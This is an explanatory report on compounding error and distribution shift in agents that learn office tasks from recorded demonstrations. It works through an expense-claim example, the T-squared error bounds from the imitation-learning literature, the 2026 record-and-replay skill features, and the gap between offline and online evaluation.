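# Compounding error and distribution shift in agents trained on recorded demonstrations

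## How an agent learns from a recording

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone doing it, rather than from hand-written rules or trial and error with a reward. Robotics researchers have long used it for driving and handling objects, and the same idea now applies to office software. Here, an agent is a program that reads the screen and operates the mouse, keyboard or browser. For example, a person files an expense claim once with a recorder running, and the agent files the later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both released features of this kind in the summer of 2026.

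An agent trained on a recording can fail in two ways. It can make a mistake and land on a screen that the recording never showed, where it has nothing to copy and will probably make another mistake. The website can also change after the recording, so that even a perfect imitation of the person no longer fits the page. The two failures look similar because the agent faces an unfamiliar screen in both cases, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

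### One expense claim, step by step

Suppose an employee is using a web form to claim a £23.40 taxi fare. She opens the expenses site (step 1), clicks "Expenses" and then "New report" (2 and 3), and gives the report a title (4 and 5). She clicks "Add item" (6), opens the category menu and picks "Taxi" (7 and 8), fills in the date (9 and 10) and the amount (11 and 12), and chooses "Sales" as the cost centre (13 and 14). Then she attaches the receipt (15 and 16), ticks a declaration (17), saves the item (18) and clicks "Submit" (19). A confirmation page appears with a report number, and she stops (20).

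A *demonstration* is a recording of what was on the screen and what the demonstrator did at each step of a task. The demonstrator is usually a person but can be a stronger model.

Before each step, the agent receives an *observation*, which can take several forms. A screenshot contains only pixels. The page structure, or DOM, is the browser's tree of every element on the page with its tags, identifiers and text, including much that users never see. The accessibility tree is a reduced version that browsers build for screen readers. It lists each control by role, name and state (for example, a button named "Submit" that is currently disabled), which is compact and convenient if the site's developers labelled their controls properly. The agent then takes an *action*, which can be a click, some typing, a choice from a menu or the decision to stop.

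Each step $t$ consists of an observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ that follows it. The complete sequence of these pairs is a *trajectory*, written $\tau$, and the number of steps, $T$, is the *horizon*, here 20. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far. On a form like this one, the title may have scrolled out of view by step 15, and the current screenshot alone would not show whether the agent had already typed it. So *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), which deals with command-line agents, gives the policy the whole history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$. Many textbook treatments instead use a single state $s$ and assume that it contains everything relevant.

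### What the training loss measures

*Behavioural cloning* is the plainest way to turn demonstrations into a policy. It is ordinary supervised learning: the model predicts the demonstrator's next action, and training shifts its weights, $\theta$, towards the recorded answer. The standard loss is an average over all the recordings, to which a single recording of $T$ steps contributes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

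Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after history $h$. Each recorded step adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. If the policy gives "Taxi" a probability of 95% at step 8, that step adds about 0.05. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 1% it adds 4.6, so confident disagreement with the recording raises the loss far more than mild doubt does. A policy that gave 95% to every recorded action on the form would have a total loss of about 1.03.

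In practice, training splits each trajectory into separate state-action pairs. The algorithm in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) pools the pairs from all the recordings, then draws small random batches and adjusts the weights after each one. The employee's single recording becomes 20 training examples, shuffled in with everyone else's. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that move among pedestrians, writes the loss as an average over such pairs, which differs from the formula above only by a constant factor on a fixed dataset. For continuous actions, it uses the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one, which would suit a click given as screen coordinates. The logarithm is the natural fit for a choice among named buttons.

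The trouble is in the part of the formula to the right of the bar. Every history $h_t$ comes from the dataset, so every one of them is a situation that the *demonstrator's* actions produced. When the agent runs alone, its own actions produce the histories. Writing $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy, training minimises the first of these quantities, while the user cares about the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi^*}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\text{cost}(\tau)\big].$$

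The first is an average over situations the demonstrator reached, with $a^*$ the demonstrator's action in each. The second is the average cost of whole runs in which the agent made every choice. The cost might be the number of wrong steps, or 1 for a failed claim and 0 for a correct one.

The loss on these recordings doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes. Two policies could each give 95% probability to every recorded action on the expense form, and both could occasionally pick "Mileage" at step 8 when they should pick "Taxi". One then reopens the menu and corrects the choice, while the other types 23.40 into the next box and continues. Their losses are identical because no recording contains the situation in which they differ, and nothing in further training on the same recordings favors the policy that recovers.

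*Reinforcement Learning Agent for a 2D Shooter Game* (2025) gives the usual description of the consequence. The learned policy may meet states that differ from the expert's, and small prediction errors can then compound until the agent reaches states its data barely covers. *Compounding error* is the growth of total cost with the horizon that occurs because one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. How fast the cost can grow depends on the assumptions. Theorists treat the gap between training and performance in a run as a separate step in the proof. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), for instance, first establishes that cloning with the log loss satisfies a supervised-learning guarantee, then translates that guarantee into performance in a run.

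People still use the method because it is simple and the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error. The shooter-game paper recommends it where exploration is unsafe or demonstrations are plentiful. An expenses system is a fair example of the first case, since no finance department wants an agent to submit practice claims to learn which ones are rejected.

### Three uses of one recording

Behavioural cloning is only one thing to do with a recording, and the commercial features of 2026 mostly do something else.

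The oldest option is the *replay script*, which stores the recording as a fixed list of actions and repeats them exactly. Each action needs a *locator*, the stored description (an identifier, a path through the page structure, some visible text or a pair of coordinates) that the script uses to find its element. For the expense form, one line of the script might amount to "find the element whose identifier is `amount` and type 23.40". The actions, their order, the locators and the typed values are all fixed at recording time, unless somebody replaces the values with variables. On an unchanged site, the script is fast, uses little compute and is exactly repeatable. But it cannot detect that a page now means something different, so it can break when a developer renames a button.

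A *trained policy* needs many recordings, since 20 examples from one afternoon teach a model very little. Training fixes the policy's weights, which are shaped by the sites, layouts and wordings in the recordings. The policy then computes each action from the current screen, so if it was trained on enough variety, it may well still find "Submit" after it has moved to the left. However, nobody can correct the policy by editing a line in its weights. When the company changes its rule on cost centres, the usual fix is to collect more recordings and train again.

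In the last use, a model examines the demonstration and writes out a procedure, which a general-purpose model then reads whenever the task comes up. This procedure is a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions, in text or code, that an agent consults or calls when it does a task. The recording doesn't change any weights, so the loss above plays no part in making the skill, though it may have been used much earlier, on other data, to train the general-purpose model. The text stays fixed, and the model that reads it chooses the clicks during the run. A vendor can even replace the model between runs without changing the skill.

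A single recording still does not show which of its details matter. The employee chose "Sales" at step 14, perhaps because all of her claims go to Sales, or perhaps only because this taxi ride took her to a sales meeting. If the skill is wrong about this, the error will be written in plain English, so she can read it and fix it.

Scripts and skills also overlap. OpenAI describes a skill as a manifest file called SKILL.md plus optional scripts, references and assets. If one of those scripts contains locators for the expense form, it is a replay script and has the same problems as any other.

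### The recording features of 2026

OpenAI's version, Record & Replay, has been available since June 18, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Watch A Video And Learn Your Job*. It was released in the macOS app for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. An update has since turned that app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*. The first release was not available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Record & Replay requires Computer Use, which lets Codex operate applications on the user's machine. In *Introducing Record & Replay*, OpenAI uses the expense report as its first example and promises an "inspectable, editable skill".

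The user selects "Record a skill", approves the request to record, does the task and stops the recording. OpenAI's documentation page *Record & Replay* lists what the drafted skill then contains: when to use it, the inputs, the steps and a way to check the outcome. For the taxi claim, the inputs would be the date, the amount and the receipt file, and the check would be a confirmation page with a report number. To run the skill, the user starts a new thread and supplies the values that have changed.

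Despite the name, Codex uses the skill as "reusable context" rather than literally replaying the recording. It completes the task with whatever tools it has, which may be Computer Use, browser actions or an installed plugin. If the expenses system has a plugin, the later run might never open the form that the employee recorded.

The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task* ends with the word "forever", but OpenAI says only that the feature "works best when the steps are stable and the success criteria are clear". The employee knows whether her own steps are stable, but the company that runs the expenses site controls whether the page changes. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* tells developers to define success in measurable terms before they write a skill, and separates outcome goals (did the task complete?) from process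 goals (did the agent follow the intended steps?). A report number on the confirmation page is easy to check, but it shows only that the system accepted a claim, not that the claim was right.

Anthropic's feature followed in July, inside Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app for office tasks. It works only on Macs, for subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Sood (2026), in *Forget prompts*, suggests tasks such as organising invoices in a spreadsheet or preparing a weekly sales report. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a similar earlier function, "Record a workflow", for its Chrome browser extension in December 2025.

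Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* explains that the user sends a screen video of up to about ten minutes, together with clicks, typing and, if the microphone is on, spoken commentary. Anthropic recommends talking throughout, because narration can explain what the screen doesn't show, such as why the user skips a step or how she chooses between two options. This directly addresses the "Sales" ambiguity, as does OpenAI's tip to tell Codex beforehand which inputs might vary. Both tips depend on the user noticing that she made a choice, and people who have filed the same form for years often don't.

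Claude then proposes a new skill, or changes to an existing one if the recording overlaps it, and the user can read the proposal before saving. Anthropic does not retain the video or audio afterwards, but a set of screenshots stays with the task until the user deletes it. If someone later wonders why the skill contains an odd instruction, the only record of the user's spoken explanation will be what Claude wrote down.

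Neither company's help page gives a success rate for recorded skills, on the original interface or a changed one, so evidence on whether written skills help has to come from research on similar systems.

### Two ways for the later run to differ

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets in use. A written skill has no training data in the strict sense, so for such a skill the term refers to differences from the situations in the recording.

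In the earlier example of a wrong menu choice, the agent picks "Mileage" at step 8, and the form replaces the amount box with boxes for distance and vehicle type. The website hasn't changed since the recording, and the agent is on an unfamiliar screen because of its own action. This is *policy-induced shift*, which much of the literature calls covariate shift. How much harm it does depends on *recoverability*, meaning how easily a competent actor could still finish the task after one wrong action. Recovery takes two clicks here, but after a premature "Submit" it might require an email to the finance department.

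Suppose the agent has made no mistakes but finds no cost-centre menu at step 13. Last week, the vendor moved that field to a second page and renamed "Submit" to "Send for approval". This is *interface drift*, distribution shift caused by changes to the website or application after recording. The employee would see the same unfamiliar page. Interface drift can also cause a *silent failure*, in which a run reports success or raises no error even though the result is wrong. For example, if the vendor has swapped two text boxes and a script finds them by position, the script may enter the wrong values, submit the claim and report success.

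If the original demonstrator took the agent's place, policy-induced shift would disappear, but she would still face interface drift whenever the site had changed. Of the three uses of a recording, a replay script is exposed mainly to interface drift. It makes no choices, so on an unchanged site it has little opportunity to leave the recorded path, apart from accidents such as a slow page load. A trained policy or a model reading a skill can suffer from both problems.

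Some differences come from neither a change in the site nor a mistake by the agent. If next month's claim is for a hotel in euros, the form may show an exchange-rate box that did not appear for the taxi claim. The obvious way to handle such differences is to train on more varied recordings.

The causes of a failed run tend to occur together. For example, a renamed button leads the agent to click "Save draft", which opens a drafts page that no recording covers. Whoever reads the log has to find the first screen that differed from the recording and check whether one of the agent's earlier actions caused the difference.

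## Compounding error: how cost grows with task length

If the website never changes and next month's claims look like last month's, the agent reaches unfamiliar screens only through its own mistakes. How much harm a mistake does then depends on what the agent does on those screens.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives an example from a video game, in which a model learns to predict a person's steering angle from the screen image. When the model drives, it leaves the road three or four times a lap. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge of the road, and the recordings contain almost no images from there. The model isn't too simple, since even a linear predictor is adequate for the task. It hasn't memorised its training data either, since its error on held-out images is close to its training error. More recordings of the same kind don't fix the problem.

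In ordinary supervised learning, a mistake doesn't change the next input, so a model that mislabels photographs at a rate of $\epsilon$ makes about $T\epsilon$ mistakes on $T$ photographs. When the $T$ predictions are steering decisions, the general guarantee only limits mistakes to the order of $T^2\epsilon$, rather than the $T\epsilon$ that Bagnell says one would hope for.

### Where the square comes from

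The quadratic guarantee comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). It assumes that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. It also assumes that, in the situations the demonstrator reaches, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the $T$ steps. It assumes nothing about the policy in other situations, so the agent might do anything after its first deviation.

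Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, worked on the problem at the same time and gave a short proof of this kind. Imagine that the employee files the claim herself while a program notes, before each of her actions, what the policy would have done. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of disagreements is $T\epsilon$, so the chance of at least one disagreement is no more than $T\epsilon$. If there is none, the agent working alone would have done exactly what she did. Therefore

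$$P(\text{the agent ever deviates}) \le T\epsilon.$$

Once the agent has deviated, the proof has to allow for the worst, which is a cost of 1 on every step. A run has $T$ steps, so the damage is at most $T$:

$$\text{expected extra cost} \;\le\; T\epsilon \times T \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps a single mistake can spoil. Lowering the error rate on the recordings makes the first mistake less likely, but it doesn't limit how many later steps that mistake can spoil.

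This is an upper limit, and the cost will be lower on most tasks. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that nobody can tighten it without further assumptions, because some problems reach it. In the 2010 example, the policy's expected cost is $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$, where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's cost.

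Putting all of the error into the first step gives that formula. A policy with an average error rate of 1% on a 20-step task could get the first step wrong 20% of the time and make no other mistakes on the demonstrator's path. If a wrong first step ruins the whole run, the expected loss is $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ steps, which equals $T^2\epsilon$. On a 100-step task, an agent with the same error rate could click the wrong item on the opening menu every time and get the other 99 steps right on the recordings. It would have 99% accuracy on the recordings but never finish a task.

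### One per cent error, worked through

Usually the errors will be more spread out. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 1% at every step and that the agent never recovers, so it loses the step on which it went wrong and all the later ones. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this case to explain the bound. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$ steps, which gives an expected loss of

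$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;=\; T-\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\Big(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\Big).$$

For the 20-step expense claim, the chance of no mistake is $0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$, and the agent loses about 2 steps on average. For a 100-step task, the chance falls to 0.37 and the average loss rises to about 37 steps. The task is five times as long, but the loss is about 19 times as large. If the agent recovered immediately, so that each mistake wasted only one step, it would lose an average of 0.2 steps on the expense claim and 1 step on the 100-step task.

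Real agents will often be in between. The table also includes a case in which, after an error, the agent has a 10% chance at each later step of getting back to where the demonstrator would be.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistake | Steps lost, no recovery | Steps lost, 10% chance of recovery per step | Steps lost, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 | 8.4 | 1 |
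| 500 | 0.007 | 402 | 45 | 5 |

The loss in the no-recovery column can't grow quadratically forever, because a run can't lose more steps than it has. On very long tasks, the agent loses nearly all of them. In the 10% column, the loss soon becomes almost linear in task length. A mistake there lasts ten steps on average, so the agent loses a little under ten steps for each of the $T\epsilon$ expected mistakes.

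This is why Bagnell recommends reading $T$ as an *effective* horizon, which can mean how long any one mistake can propagate, rather than as the literal number of decisions. For example, a 500-step job might consist of 25 expense claims of 20 steps each. If the agent starts each claim from wherever the last one left it, a mistake in the second could spoil the remaining 23, and the expected loss is 402 steps. If an agent with the same policy goes back to a clean home page before each claim, the job becomes 25 separate 20-step tasks, and the expected loss is about 49 steps.

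An agent can also recover by accident. Ross and colleagues describe an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last output. The formula for the expected number of wrong items matches the case where every error switches the model between a right track and a wrong one, so that a second error undoes the first. At a 1% error rate, it gives 1.9 wrong items out of 20 and 29 out of 100. Accidental recovery lowers the number of wrong items a bit on the longer sequence, but for small error rates the number still grows quadratically with length.

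### What recoverability adds

Ross and colleagues also give a bound that accounts for recovery. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the expected extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Picking "Mileage" instead of "Taxi" adds about 2 steps, so if no mistake in a 20-step claim were worse than that, the bound would be 0.4 steps. A premature "Submit" could add as many as $T$ steps, and the bound would then be no better than $T^2\epsilon$.

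However, the $\epsilon$ in this formula, unlike the one above, is the agent's error rate in the situations its own runs reach, including those after a mistake, so it can be large even when the loss on the recordings is low. The guarantee needs both a forgiving task and an agent that behaves sensibly after a mistake. DAgger, the training method in the same paper, is meant to produce such an agent by collecting the demonstrator's corrections on the agent's own runs.

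### When only the finished task counts

All of these calculations charge for each spoiled step, but many office tasks don't work that way. The claim either goes through correctly or it doesn't, and an agent that was lost for fifteen steps has failed no more than one that was lost for two. If a failed run costs 1 in total and a successful one costs 0, a deviation can do at most 1 unit of damage instead of $T$, so

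$$P(\text{agent fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{demonstrator fails}) + T\epsilon.$$

The growth is now linear, although the agent is unchanged and may be just as unable to recover from a mistake. Both bounds have the form $T\epsilon \times R$, where $R$ is the largest possible loss in one run. Setting $R=T$ gives the quadratic bound, and $R=1$ gives the linear one.

With a 1% error rate per step, the linear bound on added failure probability is 0.20 for the 20-step claim, close to the exact no-recovery figure of 0.18. At 100 steps the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1, while the exact figure is 0.63. Even with linear growth, guaranteeing no more than 5% added failures requires an error rate below 0.25% per step on a 20-step task and below 0.05% on a 100-step task.

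The linear version suits a single expense claim. The quadratic version fits better when an agent processes a hundred invoices in one session, because each wrong invoice has its own cost and an early mistake, such as the wrong currency setting, can affect all the rest. $R$, the most that a run can lose, can also be a sum of money rather than a number of steps. If an agent can pay the wrong supplier, for example, that sum may have little to do with the length of the run.

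Not every deviation is a mistake, however. Syed and Schapire describe a demonstrator who always has two equally good actions and picks between them at random. A deterministic imitator will disagree with her at least half the time and still do the job perfectly, so with $\epsilon$ at 0.5 the bounds above are useless. Someone who sometimes enters the date before the amount and sometimes after is a mild case of this.

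Their own guarantee allows for demonstrators who vary, but its bound on the loss grows with the square root of the error rate $\epsilon$. When each step is worth at most 1, the loss is at most $2\sqrt{\epsilon}\,T^2$, so halving the bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. If the demonstrator is close to optimal, the bound can use $\epsilon$ instead of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, but it then has $T^3$ instead of $T^2$ and an extra term for how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. A measured disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the people in the recordings were.

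### A falling success rate is not proof of compounding

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if no mistake leads to another. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99 and any wrong step ruins the task, a task of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $0.99^T$, or 37% at 100 steps. In this report, errors compound only if one mistake makes later mistakes more likely.

Suppose two agents attempt a 100-step task. One has a 1% chance of error at every step, regardless of earlier mistakes. The other has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, then gets every later step wrong. Both complete 37% of their runs without a mistake. If one mistake is enough to fail, their success rates are identical at every task length, so a plot of success against length can't distinguish them. They differ in the average number of wrong steps per run, which is 1 for the first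 agent and 37 for the second.

Telling them apart requires comparing, within the runs, the error rate just after a mistake with the error rate at similar steps where no mistake came before. The steps have to be similar because a badly designed page can cause several errors in a row when every field on it is confusing, and those errors could be mistaken for compounding.

The product formula can also be too pessimistic. Success rates will be higher than $0.99^T$ if the agent corrects its errors or if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have no error risk and the other half have a risk of 2% per step, so that the average is still 1%. At 100 steps, the overall success rate is 57% instead of 37%, because the risk-free tasks always succeed. Since error correction and varied difficulty can both raise success rates, the shape of the curve that researchers have measured for language-model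 agents on longer tasks is weak evidence of its cause.

### How many recordings a long task needs

The analysis so far takes the error rate as given, but a company planning to train an agent can only choose the number of recordings, $N$. It might also hope that a better algorithm than behavioural cloning would avoid the quadratic growth.

The 2010 example shows that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ can lose $T^2\epsilon$, but not that a learner would end up with such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues note that behavioural cloning solves that example perfectly after a single recording.

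They study the simplest general setting, in which a task has a finite number of possible situations, $|S|$, and the learner has no way to generalise from one to another. The sensible thing is to copy the demonstrator wherever there is a record for that situation at that step, and to guess elsewhere. All the errors then come from situations that are missing from the recordings. A situation that occurs with probability $p$ is missing from all $N$ recordings and then turns up in use with probability $p(1-p)^N$, which is never much more than $0.4/N$. Common situations are almost certainly in the data, and very rare ones hardly ever come up. Adding this over all the situations gives an error rate of about $|S|/N$ or less, and the 2010 bound turns it into a loss of at most about

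$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{N}.$$

If a task becomes twice as long, the company needs four times as many recordings to keep the same guarantee on the number of lost steps. This assumes the longer task doesn't have more kinds of situation, though it probably has more. When the demonstrator sometimes varies her actions, Rajaraman and colleagues get almost the same result, with an extra factor of $\log N$.

They then prove that no algorithm can do better on every task. Their proof uses a task with many rare situations, each occurring with probability $1/(N+1)$, so a good share of them will be missing from any $N$ recordings. The demonstrator's action leads to a new randomly drawn situation, while any other action leads to a dead end, where the agent stays for the rest of the run and earns no reward. In a situation missing from the recordings, the learner can only guess, and it loses all the remaining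 reward if it guesses wrong.

More surprisingly, letting the learner ask the demonstrator what to do while it practises doesn't help. As soon as it tries an action different from hers, it is in the dead end, where it learns nothing useful from her answers. It learns the most from a practice run by following her advice at every step, which produces exactly the same data as an ordinary recording. So it can learn no more from $N$ practice runs with questions than from $N$ recordings.

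This result applies to the worst possible task, such as an expense form that locks people out after their first wrong click. On the real form, an agent that has picked "Mileage" by mistake can ask what to do, be told to reopen the menu, and carry on with the claim. That answer gives the agent information that no recording contained. The theorem is therefore no reason to avoid collecting corrections on ordinary websites, but it does mean that their value depends on mistakes being recoverable.

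Knowing how the environment responds to actions helps even in the worst case, because the agent can plan a route back from a situation for which it has no demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues found an algorithm that uses this knowledge to reduce the growth from $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$, which at 100 steps is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) later showed that $T^{3/2}$ is the best possible rate in this setting when there are three or more situations.

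The 2021 paper also shows that if there are only three situations, the demonstrator is optimal and the reward comes only at the end, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ however long the task is. This is a toy problem. For a web task, complete knowledge of how the site responds would mean having something like a faithful test copy of it. A model that can already roughly predict what menus and back buttons do has a little of this knowledge, but the theorems don't quantify how much it helps.

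### When length drops out of the bound

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the 2024 paper by Foster and colleagues, removes the explicit dependence on $T$ for a much broader range of tasks, using only ordinary behavioural cloning with the log loss. The result requires that the total reward of a run stays within a fixed limit $R$, and that the policy comes from a class whose complexity doesn't grow with task length.

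The log loss is well suited to this because its sum over a recording is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would reproduce the whole recording. In the earlier example, a policy that gave 95% to each of the employee's 20 actions had a total loss of 1.03, so its chance of reproducing all 20 is $e^{-1.03}\approx 0.36$.

A simple case shows how $T$ can disappear. Suppose there are $M$ candidate policies, all deterministic, and that one of them is exactly the demonstrator's. The learner discards any candidate that disagrees with any step in any of $N$ recordings. A bad candidate that would deviate somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs survives with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$. There are at most $M$ such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is no more than $Me^{-pN}$. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every remaining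 candidate satisfies

$$P(\text{deviates somewhere in a run}) \;\le\; \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{N}.$$

Multiplying by $R$ gives the extra cost. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent deviates in at most 1% of runs, whether a run has 20 steps or 100. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for cloning with the log loss.

This is consistent with the $T\epsilon$ result, which describes what happens if the task gets longer while the per-step error rate stays the same. Here, the number of recordings stays the same. A longer recording contains more steps that can reveal a bad candidate, so the per-step error rate falls as $T$ rises, which cancels the effect of having more steps. However, longer recordings take more time to make. A thousand recordings of a 100-step task take about five times as long as a thousand recordings of a 20-step one.

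The bound can still depend on task length through $M$. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, with ten candidates for each rule, then $M = 10^T$, and its logarithm is proportional to $T$. With the same 1,000 recordings, the bound on the chance of deviating is 5% for 20 steps and 23% for 100. If the cost limit $R$ also grows in proportion to $T$, the bound on total cost is quadratic in $T$ again. This makes the result consistent with that of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose learner has to find the right action separately for every situation at every step. The logarithm of the number of such policies is proportional to $|S|T$, so with $R=T$ the bound matches their $|S|T^2/N$, apart from a factor that depends on the number of actions.

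A neural network uses the same weights at every step rather than a separate rule for each, which is presumably closer to the good case. What it has learned about text boxes on one page can help it on the next. But a longer task often involves more kinds of page and more to remember, and a policy that can handle them may have to come from a richer class. It is hard to put a useful number on $\ln M$ for a large pretrained model. The result shows that length need not hurt, but a company can't use it to predict its own agent's failure rate.

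The assumption that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly is strong, and Bagnell calls assumptions of this type generally far too strict. The agent may not see the same information as the person. If the employee read the amount from a paper receipt on her desk, no policy that sees only the screen can reproduce what she typed, however many recordings there are. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study situations where the learner can't replicate the expert everywhere. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and they argue that the learner has to interact with the environment. That seems right for web agents too, since an agent that is bound to make some errors needs to find out which ones are tolerable.

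### Clicks, typed text and pointer coordinates

Every bound so far counts how often the agent's action differs from the demonstrator's. This works when the action is a choice from a list, but not when it is a real number. If the employee turned a dial to 41.2 degrees and the policy outputs 41.2003, that counts as an error. Exact matches almost never happen, so the error rate is practically 100% and the bounds are uninformative, even though the policy may be excellent. One has to measure the distance between the actions instead, but the environment can magnify small distances.

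*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that in some physical control problems, the kind involved in moving a robot, any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than the error achievable on the demonstrator's data. This happens even under conditions that seem favourable: the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, which means that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, both when nobody is steering and when the demonstrator is. As an example of exponential growth, an error that grows by 10% per step is about 7 times its original size after 20 steps and nearly 14,000 times after 100.

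Errors can grow even in a stable system because the imitator is part of the loop, and its own corrections can make the loop unstable. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and can't tell from the recordings which one is real. Each demonstrator's way of steering would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. Any smooth policy that imitates well will destabilise one of the two systems, and small errors will then grow in that system.

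In a test on a simulated system built to be difficult, ordinary behavioural cloning accumulated large errors. Doing nothing or acting at random produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

The result applies to any method that learns only from recordings, so a better training algorithm doesn't avoid it, but a different kind of policy can. In the simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or use more complicated randomness reduced the problem. With sufficiently varied demonstrations, even plain cloning avoids the worst growth. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings is guaranteed to avoid exponential growth.

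Most of an agent's actions on a website are discrete, so the relevant results are the bounds in $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$ and the work on the log loss. Clicking a named button, choosing "Taxi" from a list and ticking a box are all choices from a finite set. Typed text is also discrete, since it is a sequence of characters or word fragments, and the user usually wants an exact match. If the correct amount is 23.40, for example, entering 28.40 is an error even though only one digit differs.

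An agent that works from screenshots may have to produce pointer coordinates, which look continuous, but a web page usually cancels small errors in them instead of magnifying them. If a button is 80 pixels wide, a click ten pixels from its centre leads to the same next page as a click in the middle, so the error doesn't carry over to the next step. The exponential result requires a system that responds smoothly to small differences, and a page with buttons doesn't. An error matters only when the click lands outside the button, and it then counts as a wrong choice like any other in the discrete analysis.

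Many models that click on a screen write coordinates as digits, so the log loss treats them as text, and a prediction that is one pixel off counts as wrong. An error rate $\epsilon$ based on exact coordinates will therefore be far too high. Counting the clicks that miss the right element gives a value much closer to the $\epsilon$ in the bounds.

Some actions on a screen are continuous. Scrolling is a borderline case, because stopping 20 pixels too early changes the screenshot slightly, which could influence the next prediction, but the controls on the page still work as before. Dragging to draw an outline around an object in an image editor is a clearer case. Each small movement starts where the last one ended, without the margin for error that a button gives a click. An agent that has learned to do this from recordings can therefore accumulate errors in the same way as a robot arm.

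## Why accurate prediction on recordings does not ensure finished tasks

An agent's error rate on recordings is easy to measure. In *offline evaluation*, the evaluator shows the agent one screen from a recording and the demonstrator's actions up to that point, then checks whether the agent predicts the next recorded action. In *online evaluation*, the agent acts on a working website or application and must continue from the results of its own actions. A person or program then judges whether it finished the task.

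Offline scores can overstate or understate an agent's ability to finish a task. Suppose two agents take an offline test on the 20-step taxi claim. One picks "Mileage" at step 8. The other clicks the amount box at step 9, whereas the employee filled in the date first. After each mismatch, the evaluator puts the agent back on the recorded path, and both agents get every other step right. Both score 95% on steps, and both fail the task if the evaluator requires every step to match. On the live form, the agent that enters the amount first files a correct claim, while the one that picked "Mileage" may never finish.

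### Half the steps, a twentieth of the tasks

The best-known offline test of this kind for web agents is *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023). It contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with snapshots of each page and an average of 7.3 actions per task. A step counts as correct only if the agent picks the right element and performs the right action on it, such as typing the right text. A task counts as successful only if every step is correct.

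On new tasks from websites in the training data, the model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of tasks. A smaller model from the same family got slightly fewer steps right (50.3%) but more tasks (7.1%), though the difference in tasks is only about five out of 252. On unfamiliar websites, the first model got 38.9% of steps and 5.1% of tasks right. These were small language models by today's standards, so the scores are out of date.

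The task score is low because a task requires about seven correct answers in a row. If every step had an independent 52% chance of success, a task of average length would succeed less than 1% of the time. The real figure is higher, presumably because tasks differ in length and difficulty. The low score is not evidence of compounding error, because the evaluator supplied the correct history at every step, so a mistake at one step could not affect the next.

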